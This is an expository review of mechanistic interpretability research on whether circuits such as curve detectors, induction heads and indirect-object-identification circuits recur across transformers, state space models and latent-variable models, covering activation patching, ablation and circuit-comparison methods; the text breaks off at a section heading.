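# Whether interpretability findings about discrete circuits generalise across neural architectures

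## Circuits, architectures and training objectives

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Training, rather than a programmer, sets a network's weights, the numbers that govern its arithmetic, so nobody knows beforehand how the network will arrive at its answers. Researchers have traced some abilities of neural networks to small sets of parts, which they call circuits. Most of this work concerns the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers also use other designs for text, images and video, and train them for quite different goals. If circuits recur across these networks, findings about transformers will remain useful even if another design replaces the transformer. Otherwise, researchers will have to repeat much of the work for each new design.

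### Features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) examines InceptionV1, an image classifier, neuron by neuron. Each layer of the network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. A feature is a property of the input that these activations track. It corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, which in simple cases is a single neuron. The paper's best-documented features are a family of curve detectors. Each neuron responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together the neurons cover every orientation.

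The weights that feed a curve detector show how it works. They form a small grid in which the positive weights lie along a curve. At each point on that curve, simpler detectors in the previous layer excite the neuron if their orientation matches the curve there and inhibit it if their orientation is opposite. To check this, the researchers set all the weights by hand to follow the same pattern, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the learned ones.

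A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that carries out one identifiable computation. The components may be neurons, feature directions or larger blocks. Real circuits seldom fit this definition neatly. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

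Olah and colleagues also proposed the universality hypothesis, which holds that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. In four image classifiers (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), they had seen curve detectors and neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth surface on the other. They called this evidence anecdotal. It is narrow too, because all four models are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights across an image.

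They also warned that correlation between two features is weak evidence that they are the same feature, since a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies will fire on many of the same photographs. They wanted to match features over several layers of many models and then check that the weights between those features have the same structure. A strong form of universality would allow something like a periodic table of visual features. Without it, researchers would have to pick a few important models and study each from scratch.

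### The induction circuit, step by step

A transformer language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector called the residual stream for each token position. The vector begins as a representation of the token. Each layer reads from it and adds to it using attention heads, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform the information at a single position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no multilayer perceptrons, and found attention heads that they named induction heads.

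An attention head has four weight matrices. The query matrix Q and the key matrix K determine where the head reads from. The head multiplies the residual stream at the current position by Q and the residual stream at each candidate position by K. The dot product of the resulting vectors is that candidate's score, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The value matrix V and the output matrix O determine what the head copies. V extracts information from each candidate, the head takes the weighted average of these extracts, and O writes the result into the residual stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head reads from and what it copies are separable. In a model that predicts the next token, a head can read only from the current position and earlier ones.

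If a text contains the tokens A B, then other material, then A again, the model should predict B. This pattern occurs, for example, when an unusual surname that splits into two tokens appears a second time. The vectors a and b represent tokens A and B.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head gives nearly all its weight, at every position, to the position just before. At B's position it therefore picks up A's identity and writes it into the residual stream. That position now holds b + O₁V₁a, which amounts to "this token is B, and the one before it was A".
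2. In the second layer, the induction head works at the last position, where the current token is A. Its query is Q₂a. Its key at B's position is K₂(b + O₁V₁a). Training has shaped the matrices so that the score is high when the token in the query equals the token that the previous-token head wrote. The two copies of A match, and the head's attention falls on B.
3. The induction head's value and output matrices then copy B's own identity to the last position, which raises the probability of B as the next token.

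The matching works because the keys are shifted by one place, so the key for A is at the position after it. A single layer cannot do this, because B's position shares no information with the second A until an earlier layer has copied A's identity there. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and show the circuit in nearly its purest form. They trained a transformer with two layers and one head per layer to recall the label paired with an item. When they multiplied out the weight matrices, the first layer's attention scores lay along a line just below the diagonal, meaning that each position attends to the previous one. The second layer's scores lay on a diagonal that matches identical tokens. In a simplified version of the model, they proved that training can change only 19 independent quantities, however large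 the network, and found in experiments that only three of them grow, one for each step above. The proof relies on convenient assumptions, including that all weights start at zero.

Researchers cannot read the mechanism so directly from the weights of large models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token last time and makes that token more likely as the next one. Because the tokens are random, the head cannot simply be reflecting which words usually go together. Transformers of many sizes contain heads that meet this definition. However, it applies only to attention heads, which some non-transformer language models lack.

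### Architectures without attention

An architecture is the layout of a network's components, as distinct from what the network learns to do. A transformer keeps keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text and an attention head can go back to any point in it. A state space model compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. The best-known example is Mamba, and Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, write out one of its layers. A short convolution first blends each token with the few tokens just before it, giving a vector c. The layer then updates its state h by the rule

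hᵢ = F_a(cᵢ) ∘ hᵢ₋₁ + F_b(cᵢ),

where i counts positions and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. F_a(cᵢ) sets how much of the old state survives and F_b(cᵢ) is what the current input adds. The layer reads a result out of the new state, scales it by a gate that also depends on the current token, and adds it to a residual stream like the transformer's. Information thus has two routes between tokens: the short convolution for near neighbours and the state for everything further back. For a sequence such as A B … A, the pair has to enter the state when it first appears, before there is any sign that the text will need it again. Hybrid models combine layers of this recurrent sort with some attention layers.

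### Training objectives

The training objective is the quantity that training minimises. For most language models, whether transformers or state space models, it is the error in predicting the next token, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. This objective does not refer to hidden causes of the text. Latent-variable models do include such causes, as unobserved variables that explain each piece of data.

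A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two networks. The encoder takes a data point x, say an image, and returns a probability distribution q(z|x) over a few latent variables z, usually a mean and a variance for each. The decoder takes a sample of z and returns a distribution p(x|z) over images. Ideally training would raise log p(x), the log probability of the data, but computing that means summing over every possible z. Training instead raises a quantity that never exceeds it, the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

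ELBO = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x), p(z)).

The expectation E, taken over samples of z from the encoder, is the reconstruction term, which is high when the decoder can rebuild x from z. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a fixed prior p(z), normally a standard normal distribution for each latent. It penalises the information that z carries about x, so the two terms conflict. Active inference researchers use the whole objective with its sign flipped and call it variational free energy, as *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) explains.

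A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Each training step picks a noise level t and mixes an image x₀ with random noise ε to form xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, where the share of noise rises with t. The network predicts ε from xₜ, with squared error as the loss. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. The loss comes from the same bound as a VAE's, the ELBO, with the noised images serving as the latent variables and the noising process as the encoder. The ELBO then splits into one KL term per denoising step, plus two end terms. With Gaussian noise, each per-step term reduces to a weighted squared error in predicting ε. Engineers often change the weights, so the usual loss is a reweighted ELBO. Unlike a VAE, a diffusion model has a fixed encoder and latents as large as the data, so it doesn't have to compress the image into a few variables.

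Masked diffusion language models apply the idea to text, where the noise replaces tokens with a mask symbol. Training draws a masking rate t between 0 and 1, masks each token with that probability, and has the network predict the original tokens. The error on the masked tokens, divided by t and averaged over all rates, gives an ELBO on the log probability of the text, with the partly masked versions of the text as the latent variables. The model generates text by starting from a fully masked sequence and unmasking it over several passes. The network is usually a transformer, changed only so that its attention heads can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones.

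Latent prediction leaves the data out of the loss. In joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), as Huang describes them, one part of an image or video serves as context and another as target. An encoder turns the context into a representation, and a predictor uses that representation and the target's location to predict the target's representation. The loss is the squared distance between this prediction and the representation that a second encoder computes from the target. Both encoders could reduce the loss to zero by returning the same constant for every input, which would make the network useless. To guard against this, the second encoder's weights are a slow moving average of the first's. Latent prediction is a latent-variable method in a looser sense than VAEs and diffusion models are, because the representation is a fixed function of observed data and the model assigns no probability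 to the image or video itself. Huang points out that the squared error equals a log probability, up to constants, if one assumes a normal distribution of fixed width around the predicted representation, but this gives a probability model of representations only.

A model can be both a transformer and a VAE, because "transformer" names an architecture and "VAE" names a training framework. For example, a VAE's encoder and decoder can both be transformers.

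| Model | Usual architecture | Training objective | Unobserved variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style language model | Transformer | Next-token error | None |
| Mamba | State space model | Next-token error | None |
| VAE | Convolutional, but open | ELBO | A few learned latents |
| Image diffusion model | Convolutional or transformer | Reweighted ELBO | Noised images |
| Masked diffusion language model | Transformer | ELBO | Partly masked texts |
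| JEPA | Often a transformer | Error in predicted representation | None in the strict sense |

A study that compares a GPT-style transformer with a convolutional VAE changes both the architecture and the training objective, and usually the type of data too, since one network processes text and the other processes images. Any of these changes could explain the differences it finds. Wang and colleagues isolate architecture much better by comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size that uses the same tokenizer and was trained on the same text corpus, so architecture is the main difference. Comparing a next-token transformer with a masked diffusion transformer instead changes the objective while keeping the architecture nearly the same. Masked diffusion language models of this kind are both transformers and latent-variable models, so the two categories are not mutually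 exclusive.

### Modular and distributed structure

A network is modular to the extent that separate components handle separate variables or tasks, and distributed to the extent that each one is spread over many shared components. VAEs are the standard example of modular structure, because their latents often line up with separate factors such as an object's size or position. InceptionV1 contains an example of distributed structure. Olah and colleagues found a neuron there that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. They call this superposition and think it saves neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

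Whether a feature counts as distributed depends on the units chosen. A feature spread over fifty neurons is still a single direction. The individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream are arbitrary because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from and write to it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Describing a feature as spread over many of these coordinates is therefore almost meaningless, whereas describing it as spread over many attention heads or VAE latents is informative.

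Finding a circuit does not show that a network is modular, because the same attention head can belong to several circuits. To show modularity, researchers have to demonstrate that disabling a component impairs performance on one task but not on the others.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means disabling a component to see what the network can no longer do. The simplest method is to replace the component's output with zeros. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that zeros typically put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so a failure may be due more to later layers receiving unfamiliar input than to the loss of the component. Replacing the output with its average over many inputs, or with its value on another input, disrupts the network less.

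Activation patching builds on that last option, but with a carefully chosen second input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Besides the landmark, the model's activations carry other information, such as that the text is in English and concerns a location, and ablation damages all of this together. To isolate the landmark, researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in", store the output of one layer, and then run the model on the Colosseum sentence with that layer's output replaced by the stored one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the layer carries information about which landmark is in question. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the second input would instead locate where the model keeps track of language. Patching detects only what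 differs between the two inputs. The method is also called interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms, though some researchers also use "activation patching" to cover ablation.

Patching activations in only one direction can miss part of a circuit, because each direction tests something different. Putting activations from a normal run into a run on altered input tests whether they are enough to restore a behaviour. Putting activations from the altered run into the normal one tests whether the behaviour needs the activations they replace. If an output requires two components together, restoring either one alone has no effect, while breaking either one ruins the result. If either component is enough by itself, restoring one repairs the output, while breaking one does no visible harm.

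Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads in trained networks, which do little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job, and then recover much of the lost performance, about 70 per cent in one measurement. A weak ablation effect is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks a circuit, and if one architecture has more backups than another, equal ablations will make their circuits look more different than they are. Patching itself works well across architectures because it needs only an activation that researchers can overwrite, which can be the state of a Mamba layer or a latent variable in a VAE as well as an attention head.

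### Four levels at which a finding may carry over

"The circuit generalises" can mean at least four things, and the induction circuit illustrates all of them.

The weakest claim is that another network behaves the same way, predicting B after A B … A even when the tokens are random. One can test this from outputs alone. A claim about features is that both networks represent the same properties internally, such as "the token before this one was A". Researchers usually test this by looking for activations that rise and fall together on the same text, but activations can also correlate when they represent different properties that tend to occur together, as fur and dog bodies do. A claim about the algorithm is that both networks go through the same steps, here tagging each token with its predecessor, matching the tag against the current token and copying the tagged token. Testing this requires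 intervening on the intermediate steps. The most specific claim is that the same kind of component carries out each step, so that a previous-token head in one network corresponds to a previous-token head in the other.

Even two transformers can match at some of these levels and differ at others. Elhage and colleagues mention that a transformer whose residual stream contains explicit position information has a second way to build an induction head. Roughly, it can find where A occurred before and then attend to the next position, without tagging each token with its predecessor. Both versions use attention heads to produce the same behaviour, but their algorithms differ. A state space model could instead implement the tagging algorithm with different components. It has no attention heads, but its short convolution could do the tagging and its state could do the matching and copying.

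Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak universality, in which models converge on algorithms or recurring computational patterns, and strong universality, in which their internal representations also converge. They judge the weak form better supported and note that the similarity measures used as evidence for the strong form have proved fragile. Olah and colleagues asked for a test that matches features over several layers and then compares the weights between them, which would settle whether networks share both features and algorithms. However, this test requires networks built from comparable parts, and there is no weight-by-weight correspondence between an attention head and a recurrent state.

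## How consistent circuits are among transformers

If a circuit varies among transformers, there is little reason to expect it to stay the same in other architectures, so comparisons among transformers provide a baseline. They are also the easiest comparisons to make, because every transformer has attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. Researchers still need a rule for deciding whether two models contain the same circuit, and the obvious rules work poorly.

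### Deciding when two circuits are the same

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher finding that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14m, a very small language model, link adjectives to their nouns, and asks what this would imply about other models. The head numbers are uninformative, because swapping two heads within a layer, weights included, leaves the network's output unchanged. If someone retrained Pythia-14m from different random weights, the same function could appear at any head number. Layer numbers are more informative, because each layer works on the output of the layers before it.

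Trott suggests five ways in which circuits in different models can correspond. The most important is function, meaning that disabling either circuit changes behaviour in the same way. Circuits may also form at a similar point in training, lie at a similar depth, have a similar structure and similar links to other circuits, or have similar weights. Evidence supports the first four for induction heads, but Trott knows of no study that checks the fifth.

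Within a single model, head numbers do correspond, and researchers often compare circuits by how many parts they share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which divides the number of parts common to circuits A and B by the number that appear in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. A low value looks like evidence that the model does two things in two different ways.

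In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested that reading with a copying task. A model sees five random words, then a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a mixed control condition, so the statistics of the input changed while the task stayed the same. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and extracted three circuits per model in each condition, for a total of 75. To extract them, they used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the connections between components and discards each one whose ablation barely changes the output.

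The circuits differed from band to band. In Pythia-1.4b, on average only 27 per cent of the connections found in a round of extraction appeared in all five conditions, compared with 74 per cent in Pythia-70m. Even so, the larger models seem to copy rare and common words by similar mechanisms. When the researchers added the connections found for only one band to the shared ones, accuracy on the other bands rose by 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections common to at least three conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. When the researchers used activation patching to move the internal state from one band's input into a run on another's, the output followed the transplanted state at least 94 per cent of the time.

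Repeating the extraction with new words from the same band changed the circuit too. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three runs, yet the three circuits performed equally well on each other's data. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the model has redundant routes for the same signal, and small differences in the input determine which route the algorithm keeps. They studied one task in one model family and could not construct a truly different copying mechanism to check that their tests would detect one. Still, the results make it hard to treat low overlap as evidence of different mechanisms.

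They also criticise a common way of testing circuits, which keeps every output of any component in the circuit instead of only the selected connections. On a scale from 0 to 1, this looser test raised the measured accuracy of the connections shared by all conditions by 0.85 in Pythia-1.4b, because information passed through connections outside the circuit. Most earlier comparisons of circuits used the looser test.

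Between models of different sizes, overlap is not even defined, because their components don't pair up. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define sameness without any pairing. An interpretation, in their terms, is an algorithm that describes how a model does a task at some chosen level of detail. An implementation is any network that fits the description. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations, and two models are interpretively equivalent if their interpretations are. Their test for this does not require anyone to know what the algorithms are:

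1. Make two variants of the first model, h₁ and h₁*, by altering components outside its circuit for the task. Both should still run the original algorithm. Make h₂ and h₂* from the second model in the same way.
2. Measure how far apart two networks' internal representations are, by finding how badly a linear map predicts each one from the other.
3. Score one point if h₁ is at least as close to h₁* as to h₂, and another if h₂ is at least as close to h₂* as to h₁.
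4. Repeat this n times, call the total score s, and compute congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If both models run the same algorithm, variants of one model should be no closer to each other than to variants of the other. Each comparison is then equally likely to go either way, so s/n and congruity are both near 1. If the algorithms differ, variants of the same model are always closer to each other, so s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

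Sun and Toneva first measured congruity between models whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 transformers for each. Congruity was high between transformers with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so congruity also gives some idea of how different two algorithms are.

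The next experiment tested pretrained models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, on a much-studied task called indirect object identification. Given "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Anna gave the ball to", the model should continue with "Tom". Average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family and 0.92 within the Pythia family, but only 0.13 between them. A few cross-family pairs, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium, scored higher than the rest, and nobody has established why. The variants depend on circuits that other researchers had already extracted from these models, so errors in those circuits would carry over. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training text and in how they represent position, and the test cannot show which difference matters.

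### Early evidence that circuits recur

The case for consistency began with induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that these heads form abruptly, early in training, and that transformers acquire most of their in-context learning during the same short period. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts late tokens in a text than early ones. When they changed the architecture to shift when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement in in-context learning changed to match. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the in-context learning, but the evidence for large models was weaker.

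Later work made the timing predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained GPT-2 models with different batch sizes and context lengths, added published Pythia models, and fitted the formula

N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38.

Here N is the number of tokens a model has been trained on when induction heads emerge, B is the number of sequences in a batch, C is the number of tokens in a sequence, and T is a constant of about 574,000. For batches of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, this gives roughly 0.8 billion tokens. Predictions and observations correlated at 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size had no significant effect. The heads also depended on repetition in the training text. They grew stronger when more passages repeated a pair of tokens, and models given only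 16 tokens at a time never formed them. A network of another design trained on the same text is exposed to the same repetitions, which is one reason to look for a similar mechanism there.

Trott studied previous-token heads, the simpler heads that induction heads rely on, in four sizes of Pythia, with nine training runs of each size. Runs of the same size developed these heads at almost the same point in training. Larger models developed them sooner and faster, which is somewhat at odds with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that size does not affect when induction heads emerge. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not disable any of them.

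For indirect object identification, Merullo and colleagues (2024) found the same circuit in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium. Tigges and colleagues (2024) tracked circuits in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Bayat Makou and colleagues summarise the finding this way: the algorithm remained stable while the heads that carried it out changed. Larger models used more components for the same algorithm. These studies compared circuits head by head but did not test whether the differences affected the computation. Sun and Toneva's congruity scores, a different measure, support the studies' main conclusion, although the scores and the studies are based on the same circuits.

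Retrieval heads, which models need to recall something stated earlier in the input, look similarly widespread. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) scores each head by the share of requested tokens that it retrieves from the text. In every model the paper covers, only about 3 to 6 per cent of heads score above 0.1, and between 45 and 73 per cent score zero. Models made by further training a base model keep its retrieval heads. This holds for a version of Llama 2 adapted to long texts, a chat version of Qwen 1.5, and Mixtral, an expanded version of a smaller model. Such models inherit their weights, so the match is weak evidence of what separately trained models would learn. Separately trained models are alike in having few heads that do the retrieving, but those heads may or may not work in the same way.

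Factual recall, which draws on facts stored in the weights, also seemed to be localised. Meng and colleagues (2022) disrupted a GPT model's representation of the subject in sentences about well-known people and things, then patched the original activations back in piece by piece. Recall recovered most when they restored the output of middle-layer MLP blocks at the subject's last token. They then changed individual facts by editing the weights of one such block. However, Hase and colleagues (2023) showed that the layers where patching locates a fact are a poor guide to which layers to edit. MLP blocks clearly matter for factual recall in these models, but the editing results do not show that a fact is stored in the block where patching locates it.

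### Numerical comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

The weak match between GPT-2 and Pythia suggests that a circuit can be stable within a family of models and still change between families. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in newer models in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*. They gave six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and patched activations between pairs of prompts that differed only in the order of the two numbers. Swapping the numbers changed the correct answer from no to yes. Four of the models are Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and the other two are Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered at least 98 per cent of 1,000 test questions correctly.

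In Qwen2.5-3b, patching one head in layer 24 closed 37 per cent of the gap between the model's outputs on the two prompts, and patching another head in that layer closed 20 per cent. No other head closed much more than 7 per cent. When the residual stream was plotted along the two directions in which it varied most, the yes and no questions were mixed together before layer 24 and formed separate groups after it. This suggests that the two heads compute the comparison rather than just pass on an earlier result. Pushing a head's output along its main direction of variation often flipped the answer. The other Qwen models followed the same pattern, each with one or two dominant heads.

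In Llama and Gemma, the yes and no questions separated before the layer containing the most influential head. In Llama, they were already apart at layer 13, and the most influential head is in layer 15. In Gemma, they began to separate around layer 18, and the most influential head is in layer 25. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that these two models spread the computation over many components.

The patching scores support this conclusion for Gemma, whose two best heads closed 8 and 7 per cent of the gap, but not for Llama, whose two best closed 23 and 9 per cent. That is a sharper contrast than in Qwen2.5-7b, where the figures were 22 and 13 per cent. The early separation is better evidence that Llama works differently, although a plot of two directions can miss information that lies along a third. Llama and Gemma are also the two largest models in the set, so size could explain part of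 the difference. In all six models, the first digit of each number had a measurable effect on the answer. The models therefore use the same information, though they seem to process it differently.

### Consistency across inputs and specificity to tasks

Researchers usually extract a circuit from many examples at once, which can hide variation between examples. They also seldom check whether unrelated tasks would give the same circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined both problems in five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easier and a harder set of science questions.

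For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated how much patching each part of the model would change the answer, and took the top 10 per cent of parts as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. They did this twice, once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons. To measure consistency, they calculated how much of each example's circuit the task circuit covers. To measure specificity, they took the loss of accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit and subtracted the average loss from ablating the other five tasks' circuits. A gap near zero means that the other tasks' circuits are, on average, about as important to the task as its own. They ran everything with two methods of estimating importance, EAP-IG and RelP.

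| Parts | Median coverage (EAP-IG) | Median coverage (RelP) | Specificity gap (EAP-IG) | Specificity gap (RelP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 78.4% | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of attention heads and MLP blocks are therefore consistent across examples but hardly specific to their task. Neuron circuits are task-specific, but they vary from example to example. These results held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. In Gemma 2 2B, they also tested circuits made of features from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. These circuits behaved much like the neuron circuits.

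The circuits lack specificity partly because their components are large. Gemma 2 2B has 234 heads and MLP blocks in total, so a circuit of 10 per cent holds about 23 of them. With EAP-IG, MLP blocks made up more than 93 per cent of the circuits in both Gemma models. Each model has only 26 such blocks, so circuits for any two tasks were bound to overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks, belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Addition was an exception. Ablating the components found only in its circuit removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

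These results also weaken the common argument that tasks with overlapping circuits share an algorithm. Merullo and colleagues found that 78 per cent of the attention heads in GPT-2 medium's circuit for indirect object identification also serve a task about the colours of objects, and inferred that the model solves both in a similar way. If unrelated tasks overlap heavily too, the shared parts may be ones the model needs for every task. The choice of method can also affect which circuit is found more than the choice of task does. Circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56.

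The low consistency of neuron circuits is harder to interpret because Li and Subramani counted shared neurons, and Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying experiment shows that a model can perform the same computation through different parts. Showing that a model handles two examples differently would require a further test, such as swapping internal states between the examples.

Differences between inputs do sometimes go along with differences in behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight. For each type, Sun ranked some 79,000 connections in Gemma 2 2B by how much they mattered, then compared the rankings. They fell into about five groups, and problems with the longer number first were in a different group from problems with the longer number second.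 Accuracy on some pairs of types differed by more than 20 percentage points depending only on which number came first, so the model had not fully learned that order makes no difference in addition. This is a correlation, and the number of groups depends on how similar two rankings must be to be grouped together. At a looser threshold, all 64 types formed a single group. Different processing is still more plausible here than it was for the copying circuits on rare and common words, because the model's behaviour also differed.

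### Attention patterns and the behaviour they should explain

A head may show the attention pattern of an induction head without contributing much to the model's performance. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested the connection between the pattern and performance in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. They trained transformers with 130 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters either on ordinary text alone or on text with added copying exercises. Each exercise was a run of 20 random tokens followed by the same run, its reverse, or a random choice between the two. The exercises were common at the start of training and gradually disappeared, and the amount of computation was the same throughout.

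In the two smaller models, the exercises produced induction heads in earlier layers but did not make the models better at learning from examples in a prompt. These models performed about as well as models trained on ordinary text, both on standard benchmarks and on 19 simple tasks such as capitalising a word or naming the next item in a series. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text did best on the simple tasks and also had the earlier and stronger induction heads. The evidence that stronger attention patterns need not improve performance therefore comes mainly from the smaller models.

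Sabry and Belz then removed the 2 per cent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores (at least one head per layer). As a control, they removed the same number of heads at random. The table shows the change in accuracy on the simple tasks, relative to the intact model, for ordinary text and for text with forward copying exercises.

| Model size | Ordinary text, induction heads removed | Ordinary text, random heads removed | Copying exercises, induction heads removed | Copying exercises, random heads removed |
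|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Sabry and Belz infer that models trained on ordinary text depend more on a few induction heads, while training with copying exercises produces redundant ones. The raw losses from removing induction heads fit this, but the controls make it less certain. Removing random heads improved one model by 17 per cent, so the scores are noisy. At 0.5 billion parameters, subtracting the effect of random removal leaves a loss of about 10 points for ordinary text and 14 for copying exercises, which reverses the comparison. The finding that more induction-like attention did not improve performance does not depend on these ablations.

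Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found a closer link between induction heads and in-context learning. They estimated how much each training sample contributed to the induction heads of Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. They then deleted or duplicated the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, and retrained the models. Deleting the samples delayed the heads' formation and weakened in-context learning, while duplicating them advanced both. Many of these samples were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX code. Such text may also teach a model to use context in ways that do not involve induction heads, so the experiment does not isolate the heads' contribution.

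The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because the two studies measure different abilities. Chen and colleagues, like Olsson and colleagues, measure how much easier tokens become to predict later in a text. Sabry and Belz measure accuracy on tasks after a few worked examples. Aoyama and colleagues point out that Yin and Steinhardt (2025) attribute this second ability to different heads, called function vector heads. If so, induction heads could improve prediction in long texts without much improving accuracy on tasks with worked examples.

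### Which findings survive

No finding has gone through all of these tests, but the induction mechanism has done best. It appears in transformers of many sizes and at a predictable point in training, and it persisted when Bayat Makou and colleagues changed word frequencies. The connections common to all their conditions involved previous-token heads far more often than chance would predict, and in Pythia-1b they involved every induction head. In Sabry and Belz's experiment, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads for every model size and training text tested together. The evidence supports a shared algorithm, but not a fixed set of connections or a constant share of in-context learning. Induction heads are also not specific to one task, as Dutta and colleagues (2024) found that those in Llama 2 7B also serve several kinds of step-by-step reasoning.

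The circuit for indirect object identification persists across model sizes and training time within a family, but apparently differs between GPT-2 and Pythia. The localised circuit for comparing numbers has so far held only within Qwen. Every transformer examined has few retrieval heads, and it is unclear whether separately trained models implement them in the same way. For factual recall, the safest finding is that MLP blocks are important, but this is a weak basis for comparison because those blocks matter for nearly every task. A search for transformer circuits in other architectures is therefore most likely to succeed if it looks for the steps of an algorithm, and induction is the strongest candidate.

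## Small models of different architectures trained on the same recall task

The most direct way to look for the steps of induction outside transformers is to train small networks of different architectures on a task that requires those steps, using the same data and training objective. Arora, Rathi and colleagues did this with seven architectures in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (2025), then used activation patching to determine how each one solved the task.

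### Associative recall

In associative recall, a model reads a list of key-value pairs, then one of the keys again, and has to produce the value that went with it. For the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the answer is 3. An induction head does this in ordinary text. The pairings change with every sequence, so a model cannot store the answers in its weights and has to recall them from the context.

Arora and colleagues used 32 pairs per sequence and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, divided into separate sets of keys and values. The models had two layers and a width (the length of the residual stream vector) of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256. They trained on about 100,000 sequences, and only the answer counted towards the loss. For each architecture and width, the researchers tried a range of learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights) and kept the best model. They trained about 200 models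 per experiment.

The models tested were a transformer, Mamba, and five less familiar designs. H3 is an earlier state space model. Hyena replaces attention with convolutions that span the whole sequence, and BaseConv is a similar but simpler network. DeltaNet is a recurrent model that erases what its state holds for a key before it stores a new value there. Based alternates short convolutions with linear attention, a form of attention that can run with a fixed-size state.

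### Finding where a model links key and value

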